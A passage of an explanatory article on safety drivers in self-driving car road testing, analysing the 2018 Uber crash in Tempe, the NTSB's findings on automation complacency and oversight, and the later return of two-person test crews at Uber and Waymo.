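# Safety drivers in automated vehicle road testing since the 2018 Tempe crash

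## What a safety driver does, and what was known before 2018

Companies that develop self-driving cars test their prototypes on public roads. Each prototype has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software meant to perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. For most of this testing, a trained person called a safety driver rides in the vehicle, watches the road and the ADS's behaviour, and takes over the steering or brakes when the ADS makes a mistake.

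On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, and the vehicle's sole operator had been looking down at her phone. Developers, standards bodies and regulators have since changed how they select, train, monitor and report on safety drivers. It is less clear whether these changes made safety drivers a reliable protection for other road users or mainly improved the documentation of a weak one. Judging that requires an understanding of what the job demands, much of which researchers and safety engineers had worked out before the crash.

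### Why a prototype needs a supervisor

Developers test prototypes on the road to find out where they fail, so they expect failures. The risk that a developmental system poses to the public therefore depends on the redundancies and mitigations around it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The safety driver is the oldest of these protections and often the main one.

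People usually describe driving automation using the six levels of the SAE J3016 standard, which Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) summarise in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*. At Level 2, which drivers can already buy, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises and watches for hazards. At Level 3, the person must respond to a request to intervene. A Level 4 system does not rely on a person in the conditions it is designed for, and it brings the car to a safe stop if nobody responds to a request.

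These levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it yet. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues point out in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that a prototype built for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while someone sits behind the wheel ready to correct it. (Waymo is the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project.) In practice, the safety driver does something close to the Level 2 job, in a car whose designers intend to eliminate that job. A system that detects a problem can request help or stop, but the dangerous errors in a prototype are often ones it has not detected, so the driver cannot wait for a request.

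The work also differs from ordinary driving. Favaro and colleagues describe Waymo's test staff as overseeing the system while it drives and preparing to take control when a situation may exceed what it can currently do. While the system drives, they do not navigate, plan a path or operate the controls. Drivers of normal cars never have to judge a system's limits, which requires up-to-date knowledge of its abilities because these change with the software. Safety drivers supervise an unfinished system for a whole shift, whereas the owner of a Level 2 car supervises a released product on his own journeys. However, safety drivers have training, a clear assignment and an employer who can check on their work.

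### The steps of a takeover

A takeover occurs when the safety driver assumes control of steering, braking or both. It requires several steps in sequence, and each takes time.

1. The driver sees the hazard, which requires looking in the right direction and, at night, enough light.
2. The driver recognises that the system is not handling it.
3. The driver decides what to do: brake, steer, or both.
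4. The driver acts, moving a foot to the pedal or tightening a grip on the wheel.
5. The vehicle responds. Brakes need distance, and so does a swerve.

The driver has little room to react. At 40 mph, for example, a car covers about 18 metres every second. If an alert driver completes the first four steps in a second and a half, the car travels 27 metres in that time, and firm braking on a dry road takes roughly another 23, for a total of about 50 metres. A two-second glance away at the wrong moment adds 36 metres.

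The second step is unique to this job. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, an ordinary driver brakes, but a safety driver has to consider that the car may have detected the pedestrian and may be about to brake, a little later than a person would. Taking over every time would be safe for the pedestrian, but the developer would never learn what the system would have done. Waiting to find out uses up time needed for the remaining steps. In every test programme, instructions or habit determine how long drivers wait before taking over.

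Step two also explains why watching a driver's eyes cannot show whether the driver will take over. A person can look straight at a hazard and still trust the car to deal with it. Research that Favaro and colleagues review suggests that engagement depends heavily on cognitive control, by which they mean understanding that action is needed, and that this matters more than having eyes on the threat or hands on the wheel.

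### What an engineer asks before counting on a person

Chemical plants, refineries and railways have long had to decide how far to trust a person to stop an accident. They call anything relied on to do this a safety barrier. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), published by the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors in January 2017, sets out the criteria. A barrier must be effective, meaning that it can prevent the harm on its own in the circumstances likely when it is needed. Its elements must be specific to the threat and independent of the other elements that guard against the same threat. Someone in the organisation must own it, people must be able to audit its condition, and it must trace back to a requirement in the management system.

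A measure that has an owner, an audit trail and a place in the management system, but is not effective or independent enough, is in their terms a safeguard. Safeguards help, and an organisation should keep them, but it should not rely on one as a primary control. This distinction matters for safety drivers because training records, signed phone policies and shift logs can meet all the administrative criteria without showing whether the person will brake in time.

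The French industrial-risk institute INERIS uses a similar screening method. In its *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), an assessor first checks a barrier's independence, efficiency and response time, and only then rates confidence in it. The rating looks separately at how the person obtains information, diagnoses the situation and acts. French law, as INERIS quotes it, adds that a measure may enter an accident-probability calculation only if it works as fast as the event it must stop and if someone tests and maintains it.

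Four questions cover most of this, and the safety driver has trouble with each.

It is harder to tell whether a safety driver is working as a barrier against crashes than whether a pressure valve is in service, which a technician can check. A safety driver can be belted in and facing forward without paying attention, then be fully alert again a minute later.

*Is it effective in the time allowed?* That depends on the steps above and on the car's speed. McLeod and Randle complain that companies write performance specifications for equipment but rarely, if ever, for people, and often have unrealistic expectations of what people will do in the conditions in which the barrier must work. A specification for a safety driver would give the kind of event, the response and the number of seconds allowed, which an instruction such as "The driver shall remain attentive" leaves out.

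Slides by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, HSL (2016), list ways in which an operator can lose independence from the system he or she guards against: the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, sets off a device that another layer of protection also uses, or has other demands on his or her time. A safety driver does well on the first point because he or she can see the road without the car's radar and cameras. But how closely people watch a machine depends on how it has been performing, so a long run of good driving by the ADS weakens the attention needed to catch its next error.

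A safety driver is harder to test than a valve, which a plant can check every month. Testing a driver properly would mean staging realistic failures without warning, and doing this on a public road creates the danger the test is meant to measure.

Even where the answers are good, regulators limit how much risk reduction can be attributed to an operator. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British Health and Safety Executive, a low-integrity alarm that relies on an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, so the plant must assume that the operator fails at least one time in ten when a response is needed. According to INERIS, guidance for French inspectors limits an operator to the first level of its confidence scale unless there is a particular justification, and allows the second level where another person makes a redundant check.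 INERIS thinks its own method can sometimes justify the second level for one person alone.

These ceilings do not apply directly to cars. A plant operator has an alarm and often much more time to respond, while a safety driver usually has neither but has years of practice at braking for things in the road. Still, anyone who assumes that a safety driver catches 99 failures in 100 is assuming far more reliability than the process industries normally allow, and should have data to support it.

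### System failures multiplied by missed failures

The connection between the machine's errors and the person's can be written in one line:

unhandled failures per mile = system failures per mile × the share that the driver misses

"Misses" here includes reacting too late and reacting wrongly. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, base their analysis on this product of two factors. Their paper appeared a year after the crash but draws on older ideas. They argue that the two factors are related, because a person finds the system harder to supervise as it matures and fails less often. Better software therefore may not make testing safer.

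Invented numbers show what can follow.

| System fails once in | Driver misses | Unhandled failure once in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 20% | 5,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 50% | 200,000 miles |

Between the first and second rows, the software comes to fail a tenth as often, but the test vehicle becomes twice as dangerous because the share of failures the driver misses grows twentyfold. Testing becomes riskier whenever the miss share rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. This increase in risk has a limit, because the driver can miss no more than all of the failures, so a system that almost never fails is safe enough with a poor supervisor or none. The problem arises at the stage before that, when failures are too rare to keep a driver alert but still common enough that someone must catch them. Relaxing supervision at this stage because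 the software has become more reliable, as a manager would naturally want to do, is a mistake.

A single average for the miss share can also mislead. Suppose 90% of failures are obvious and the driver misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard to notice and the driver misses half. The average is about 6%, but about 85% of all unhandled failures are of the hard kind. Koopman and Osyk therefore set three conditions for a credible safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the testing is acceptably safe: the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, must manage the failure adequately, and must face a pattern of failures that a human can supervise, which better drivers alone cannot ensure.

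### Research on people who monitor reliable machines

Researchers had studied automation complacency, operators' poorer monitoring of automated systems, in experiments for 25 years by the time of the Tempe crash. The founding study is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which 40 people completed four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulator. The participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

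After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability, because its consistent behavior had led them to stop checking. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks so that people only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether the reliability was constant or varied.

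Taken literally, that second result suggests that safety drivers should do well, because monitoring is their only official task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments up to that date and likewise ties complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it.

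This is not reassuring, for two reasons. First, the simulator sessions lasted only half an hour and malfunctions kept occurring, whereas a safety driver may go hours without anything happening. According to the research that Favaro and colleagues survey, monotonous supervision tires people even when they have nothing else to do, and they respond worse the longer it lasts. Studies going back to the 1970s have recorded microsleeps and reduced brain activity even in trained airline pilots. Second, Favaro and colleagues note that drowsy drivers look for stimulation, and so they take up another task. Using a phone, for example, creates the same competition for attention that the 1993 experimenters had to build into their simulator.

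People catch rare failures less often mainly because their attention is limited and they direct it where it seems useful; laziness plays a small part. After a thousand uneventful checks, another seems pointless. A driver who has stopped following the traffic closely must also work out what is happening before acting, which lengthens the early steps of a takeover. Across many industries, human performance tends to fall as the degree of automation rises, a pattern called the "irony of automation", for which Favaro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies. They add that the size of the effect in driving was still uncertain, particularly how much long periods of monitoring degrade a driver's response.

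By 2018 the direction of the effect was well established, although its size on the road was uncertain. A developer could not have looked up what share of events its own drivers would miss, but it could have known that the share would not stay small by itself. The NTSB later found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

### Google's employee trial

The most vivid evidence from a car came from Google. In 2012 and 2013 it let employees who had not worked on its self-driving project take home a precursor to its later system. The precursor kept the car in its lane on freeways and needed constant supervision. The employees received two hours of training on what it could and could not do. Google told them the system was experimental and that they had to monitor it, and they knew cameras were recording them.

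Favaro and colleagues recount that the footage showed people using their devices extensively and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, and some slept at the wheel for extended stretches. Every participant had shown clear inattention by the end of the programme, and the effects were evident within two weeks of use. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes.

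This is the company's own account, written years afterwards, and the result supports the strategy it later pursued. It gives percentages but not the number of people or trips. The sixfold gap between long and short sessions is also less telling than it looks, because a longer session allows more time for a lapse. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and lapses came at a steady rate, about 37% of forty-minute sessions would contain one. The participants were also office workers with two hours' instruction, not professional test drivers whose jobs depended on staying alert. Even with these limitations, the account shows that people fell asleep in a moving car despite warnings that the system could fail and the knowledge that a camera was filming them.

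The trial was one of Google's reasons to stop building a product that needed a supervisor and turn to Level 4, where safety would not depend on a driver's attention. That was a sensible solution for customers, but test vehicles would still need somebody to watch them during the years before the system was good enough to drive alone. Favaro and colleagues also draw this lesson about testing, concluding that training and measures against fatigue and complacency need careful design and continual reassessment.

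### The first industry guideline, 2015

Some written guidance for test programmes existed before 2018. On 13 March 2015 SAE International, the engineering society that maintains the automation levels, issued J3018, *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2015). The 12-page document covered prototype systems at those levels on public roads and excluded driver assistance, production vehicles, closed-course testing and tests of single components. It presumed that a prototype had already passed laboratory or closed-course testing before road testing, and the precise testing regime it called for depended on the prototype's capabilities and intended level of automation.

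The 2015 edition's statement of scope does not include the test driver, whereas the scope of SAE International's *J3018* (2020) begins with driver training. SAE published the 2015 edition as an information report, which it distinguishes from a recommended practice. The report did not bind developers, though states could impose their own rules, as California had already done. It was still current when Uber's cars were driving their test loops through Tempe.

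## The Tempe crash and what investigators found

One of those loops ran 11.2 miles through downtown Tempe and along North Mill Avenue, where the speed limit was 45 mph. Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times before 18 March 2018, and the safety driver on duty that night had completed it 73 times with the automated system in control. The NTSB, whose investigators had the car's sensor data and video of the cabin, reported these figures.

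The driver was alone in a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own ADS. About 19 minutes before the crash, she heard an alert that the system was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on a tablet and soon switched the system back on. It then drove without her help until it reached Elaine Herzberg.

### The last six seconds

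Herzberg was walking across the northbound lanes from the car's left to its right, pushing a bicycle, at a place without a crosswalk. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the recordings:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards her phone |
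| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
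| 1.5 | 43.8 | Reclassifies her as unknown and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Steers left |
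| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

The car slowed slightly before the final second because it was approaching a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg. The first audible alert as the car approached her came a fifth of a second before impact, but the driver had needed three seconds to respond to an earlier alert. Herzberg died at the scene.

### Why the software did not brake

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path. It assigned a likely goal to most types of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly, and each time the software discarded her earlier positions and started tracking her again. A few seconds of continuous tracking would have shown her moving sideways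 towards the car's lane.

Uber's software could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it had consistently recognised that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse the situation. Uber was training its drivers to handle a hazard that its software could not properly anticipate, which is defensible in a prototype as long as the driver is watching.

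The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber said it had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not sound an alert when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

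Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, which was longer than it had left before impact. Braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed but probably would not have prevented the crash.

Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but because its engineers already knew the scenario, the evidence is weak on how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

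On the night of the crash, the safety driver was the main countermeasure in an emergency. According to a footnote in the NTSB report, Uber expected the driver to intervene in such situations only when a collision was imminent, not when the system had only made an error or misclassified an object. A driver who followed this closely would have had to use some of the available time to confirm that a collision was imminent.

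### How long an attentive driver would have had

The NTSB worked out that time from two starting points. The first is the radar's initial detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet from Herzberg. The car was finishing a curve and was still under an overpass. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her. The second is 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight part of the road. Herzberg was then 243 feet ahead and had just entered the lane to the left of the car's.

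The investigators used a speed of 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Police had found in tests that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared.

time to stop = speed ÷ deceleration = 64.5 ÷ 29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds

The NTSB estimated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. Measured from first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, a driver would have had 5.6 − 2.1 = 3.5 seconds to begin maximum braking. Measured from the start of the straight section of road, a driver would have had 1.8 seconds, which the NTSB gives as 1.9, presumably because it used unrounded figures. The NTSB therefore concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

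A check by distance gives a somewhat larger margin.

distance to stop = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

With 243 feet available, the driver could travel 173 feet before braking and still stop short of Herzberg, which allows about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. From 350 feet, the driver would have about 4.3 seconds. The NTSB's method is stricter because it requires the car to have stopped by the time the real car hit her. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so it could still be moving at that time without having reached her.

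A driver who reacted in a second and a half, as in the earlier example, would have had about 1.2 seconds to spare after reaching the straight, and could have spent that time wondering whether the car was about to brake by itself. This assumes maximum braking, but people often brake less hard. At 0.7 g, the car needs about 92 feet to stop, which cuts the time available to react from 2.7 seconds to about 2.3.

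A bigger uncertainty is when a person could have seen Herzberg. She wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she becomes visible on the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact. If a driver could not have seen her any earlier, even an attentive one would have had less than a second to start braking and would probably still have hit her. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video and judged that the streetlights would have lit her path sufficiently. In a police test, an officer driving the car saw a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so that distance is closer to a best case than to what a driver would manage on an ordinary shift. The NTSB said only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time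 to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which seems about right.

The safety driver looked up about one second before impact. The car was then roughly 60 feet from the point of impact and would have needed about 66 feet to stop, even if she had braked instantly.

This was one of many such glances. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her longest look down, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous loop, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just beforehand, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. A video service's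 records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

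At the investigators' request, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. It prevented the collision in 17 variations, because the slowing car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model at the same speed on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

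In the simulation, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the distance method above, this would have given even a driver looking at her phone about 1.3 seconds to hit the brakes. She might not have braked in time, but she would have had a chance to, which the last-moment alert from Uber's system did not give her. Uber also resolved the technical conflict. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority in each situation.

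Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. When the driver began training in 2017, Uber's rules required one person behind the wheel to watch the road and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat, who used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber made the change during September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. It described the change as an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars.

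The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified note-taking, but the sole driver now had to do a job that had belonged to someone else and that occasionally required looking away from the road. The phone was probably in a slot just below the tablet, so a glance at it went in nearly the same direction as a glance at the tablet. The tablet did not distract the driver before the crash, since she had last used it 19 minutes earlier. The loss of the second person mattered more. The board saw that person as someone who could spot a hazard and act on it, and as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. He said that the managers, too, had shown automation complacency.

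### Rules that Uber rarely checked

On paper, Uber's programme for safety drivers was substantial. Candidates needed a reasonable driving record and completed at least three weeks of training in classrooms, on a closed course and on public roads. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then drive with a mentor who decided whether they were ready. When the automated driving system was on, they were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. A camera filmed every driver. Uber banned phone use and classed it among the most serious disciplinary offences, punishable by dismissal.

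Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the video. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers and 40 cars. Uber described its reviews as random spot-checks but conceded that they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible offence. It could not document how often it reviewed the video, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. This count doesn't show how common phone use was, because nobody knows how many hours of video the reviewers watched, and they mostly looked where someone had already complained. Still, Uber had evidence for months that its drivers were breaking the rule, and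 it was relying on those drivers when its software failed.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this driver's footage before the crash, and no colleague had reported her. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could all be judged without measuring how well she watched the road. The move to one-person crews had also weakened the reporting system by removing the colleague best placed to see a driver using a phone.

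Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested the driver, before or after the crash. The NTSB ruled out drug or alcohol use by the driver as a factor, but it had to rely on a police specialist who examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for a test.

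### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB separates the probable cause of a crash from contributing factors. It concluded that the probable cause in Tempe was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

The NTSB then listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of the safety drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two factors outside the company. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, although the investigators could not tell whether she had misjudged the car or expected it to brake. Arizona's transportation department had also not overseen testing sufficiently.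 If a test car had somebody on board, the state imposed no safety requirements beyond those for ordinary traffic and did not ask the developer for an application.

Marc Green, who writes about human error and accident investigation, criticizes the order of this list in *Death By Uber 4*. He agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. He points out that the NTSB explained how badly people monitor reliable machines and how Uber had put this driver in that position, yet named her as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. He thinks investigators use "probable cause" to mean the event closest in time to a crash and treat earlier events as contributing factors. Readers who do not know this will mistake a statement about sequence for one about blame. He also considers the usage inconsistent, because Herzberg's step into the car's path was just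 as close in time to the crash.

The NTSB does not define the term in its report, but it reasoned that an attentive driver would likely have had time to act, so the lack of attention was decisive. It called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had failed to counter. The board states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages over an accident.

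Opening the meeting on the probable cause, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the actions of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019). In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his prepared testimony to a Senate committee for the following day, Sumwalt (2019) gave the official wording of the probable cause, then spent most of his discussion of the crash on Uber's safety culture and on federal and state oversight. *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*, from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, praised the board for concentrating on systemic causes.

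An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, and so would the emergency braking that Uber switched off, according to Volvo's figures. Asking what would have prevented the crash therefore does not settle whether the driver or Uber should be listed first in the probable cause. Green is right that the format makes one cause look more fundamental than the other, and a reader who sees only the first sentence of the probable cause will miss most of what the investigation found about Uber.

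Green goes too far, however, in treating the driver's behaviour as inevitable. The television programme was already streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Having driven 73 loops may explain why she thought this was safe, but starting a programme before setting off is different from the gradual loss of attention that psychologists measured in the laboratory. Green also blames the system for not asking her to take over in time, as he would expect of a Level 3 vehicle. But Uber required its drivers to watch the road continuously, so she was not entitled to wait for a request.

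A manager who watches the cabin video can catch a driver with a phone and enforce the phone ban. Neither measure helps much when a driver is watching the road but their attention has drifted.

### The six recommendations

By the time the board adopted its report in November 2019, Uber had restored two-person crews and installed cameras that monitored attention during drives. The NTSB said these changes began to address the deficiencies in oversight. It was more concerned that dozens of other developers were testing under rules that would not have prevented Uber's arrangements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

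The NTSB (2019) issued six recommendations in letters dated 11 December and asked for responses within 90 days. In condensed form, they were:

| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone who tests or intends to test a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment report |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Establish a process for the continuing evaluation of these reports, and determine whether the plans contain appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement where applicable |
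| H-19-49 | State of Arizona | Require developers to submit a testing application with, at least, a plan for managing the risk of crashes and operator inattentiveness, and countermeasures to prevent crashes or reduce their severity |
| H-19-50 | State of Arizona | Establish a task group of experts to evaluate applications before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Inform the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same application and expert review |
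| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Complete a safety management system for ADS testing that covers safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion |

The NTSB investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers, so it cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Of the six it made after the Tempe crash, five concern plans or reports that developers would write and officials would review, and the sixth concerns Uber's management system. None calls for a second person in the car, a maximum time between glances at the road, or a test of how quickly a safety driver responds when the system fails. The board left regulators and their experts to decide what counts as adequate monitoring of a driver.

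## The return of two-person crews, from 2018

When the NTSB issued its recommendations in December 2019, Uber had already been testing with two people in each car for almost a year. It had returned to Pittsburgh's roads in July 2018 with manually driven cars. One "mission specialist" drove while a second, in the passenger seat, recorded notable events, according to Engadget's *Uber resumes self-driving car tests, but only in manual mode* (2018). Route Fifty (2018) reported that Uber had laid off roughly 100 safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 mission specialists.

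### Uber's restart in Pittsburgh

Uber resumed automated driving on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near the headquarters of its self-driving unit. It limited the cars to 25 mph and carried no passengers. It planned to start with a few cars and run them only on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather, according to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018). Pennsylvania asked for a second person in the car only at 25 mph or above, but Uber chose to have two at all times.

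The specialist in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency. The specialist in the passenger seat entered notes on the tablet and, according to the NTSB, also acted as a redundant monitor of the surroundings and the automated system. The second person in Uber's earlier two-person crews had a narrower job. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this "co-pilot" identified abnormal driving by the car, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. Only the "pilot" had the stated duty of doing whatever was necessary to prevent an accident.

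New mission specialists took a course of at least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operated a test vehicle, even manually. People who transferred from the old job needed at least 30 hours of additional training. The course covered emergency manoeuvres, fatigue, distraction, and the limits of both Uber's system and Volvo's. It also taught the two specialists how to communicate while the car drove itself. All specialists had to pass a written test and a driving test, and recertify every year.

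The old course had also lasted three weeks and included both kinds of test, so the main additions were the communication training and the yearly recertification. Both are sensible, but hours of instruction don't measure how often a trained pair catches a failure.

The NTSB's cautious verdict, that the second operator and the attention cameras began to address Uber's poor oversight, suits the evidence, because Uber had changed so much at once that nobody could isolate the second person's contribution. The speed limit alone made a large difference. At 25 mph, a car covers 36.7 feet per second, and with the hard braking that police measured in Tempe it stops in about 23 feet instead of 70:

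time to start braking = (243 − 23) ÷ 36.7 ≈ 6.0 seconds

Herzberg was 243 feet from the Tempe car when it reached the straight. At 44 mph, the same calculation gave a driver 2.7 seconds. Uber had also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and stopped testing at night, so even a long run without crashes on the Pittsburgh loop would be weak evidence of the value of the person in the passenger seat.

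### Waymo's co-drivers

Waymo added second drivers in the same year because one of its drivers had apparently fallen asleep. In June 2018, a Waymo minivan crashed on the freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California, after its lone safety driver appeared to doze off about an hour into the drive, according to Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*. He had inadvertently turned off the driving software. TaxiPoint (2018) reported that he did not respond to the bell signalling the change to manual control or to another audio alert. The crash damaged a tyre and the bumper but injured nobody.

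Waymo then put two safety drivers in every car it tested at night, so that the second could monitor the first. By late November 2018 it had extended this to daytime shifts across its broader fleet, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018). In autumn 2018 Waymo also moved safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes, after about a year in which they had generally ridden in the passenger or back seat, according to The Information's *Waymo's Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and 'Driver Fatigue'* (2018).

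The accounts of the crash and the new crews are all based on The Information's reporting, which relied partly on unnamed sources. They do not show whether the co-drivers made Waymo's testing safer. The purpose of adding them is clear, though, because Waymo began with the night shifts, when people are sleepiest, and gave the second person a specific task that anyone sitting beside a colleague can do.

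### Three jobs for the person in the passenger seat

A second person can take over the note-taking, watch the road, watch the driver, or do all three. Each job protects the public in a different way.

When a second crew member takes the notes, the driver has one less reason to look away from the road. This makes the driver somewhat better at preventing crashes, but it does not add a second safeguard, and it would not have addressed phone use by the driver in the Tempe crash.

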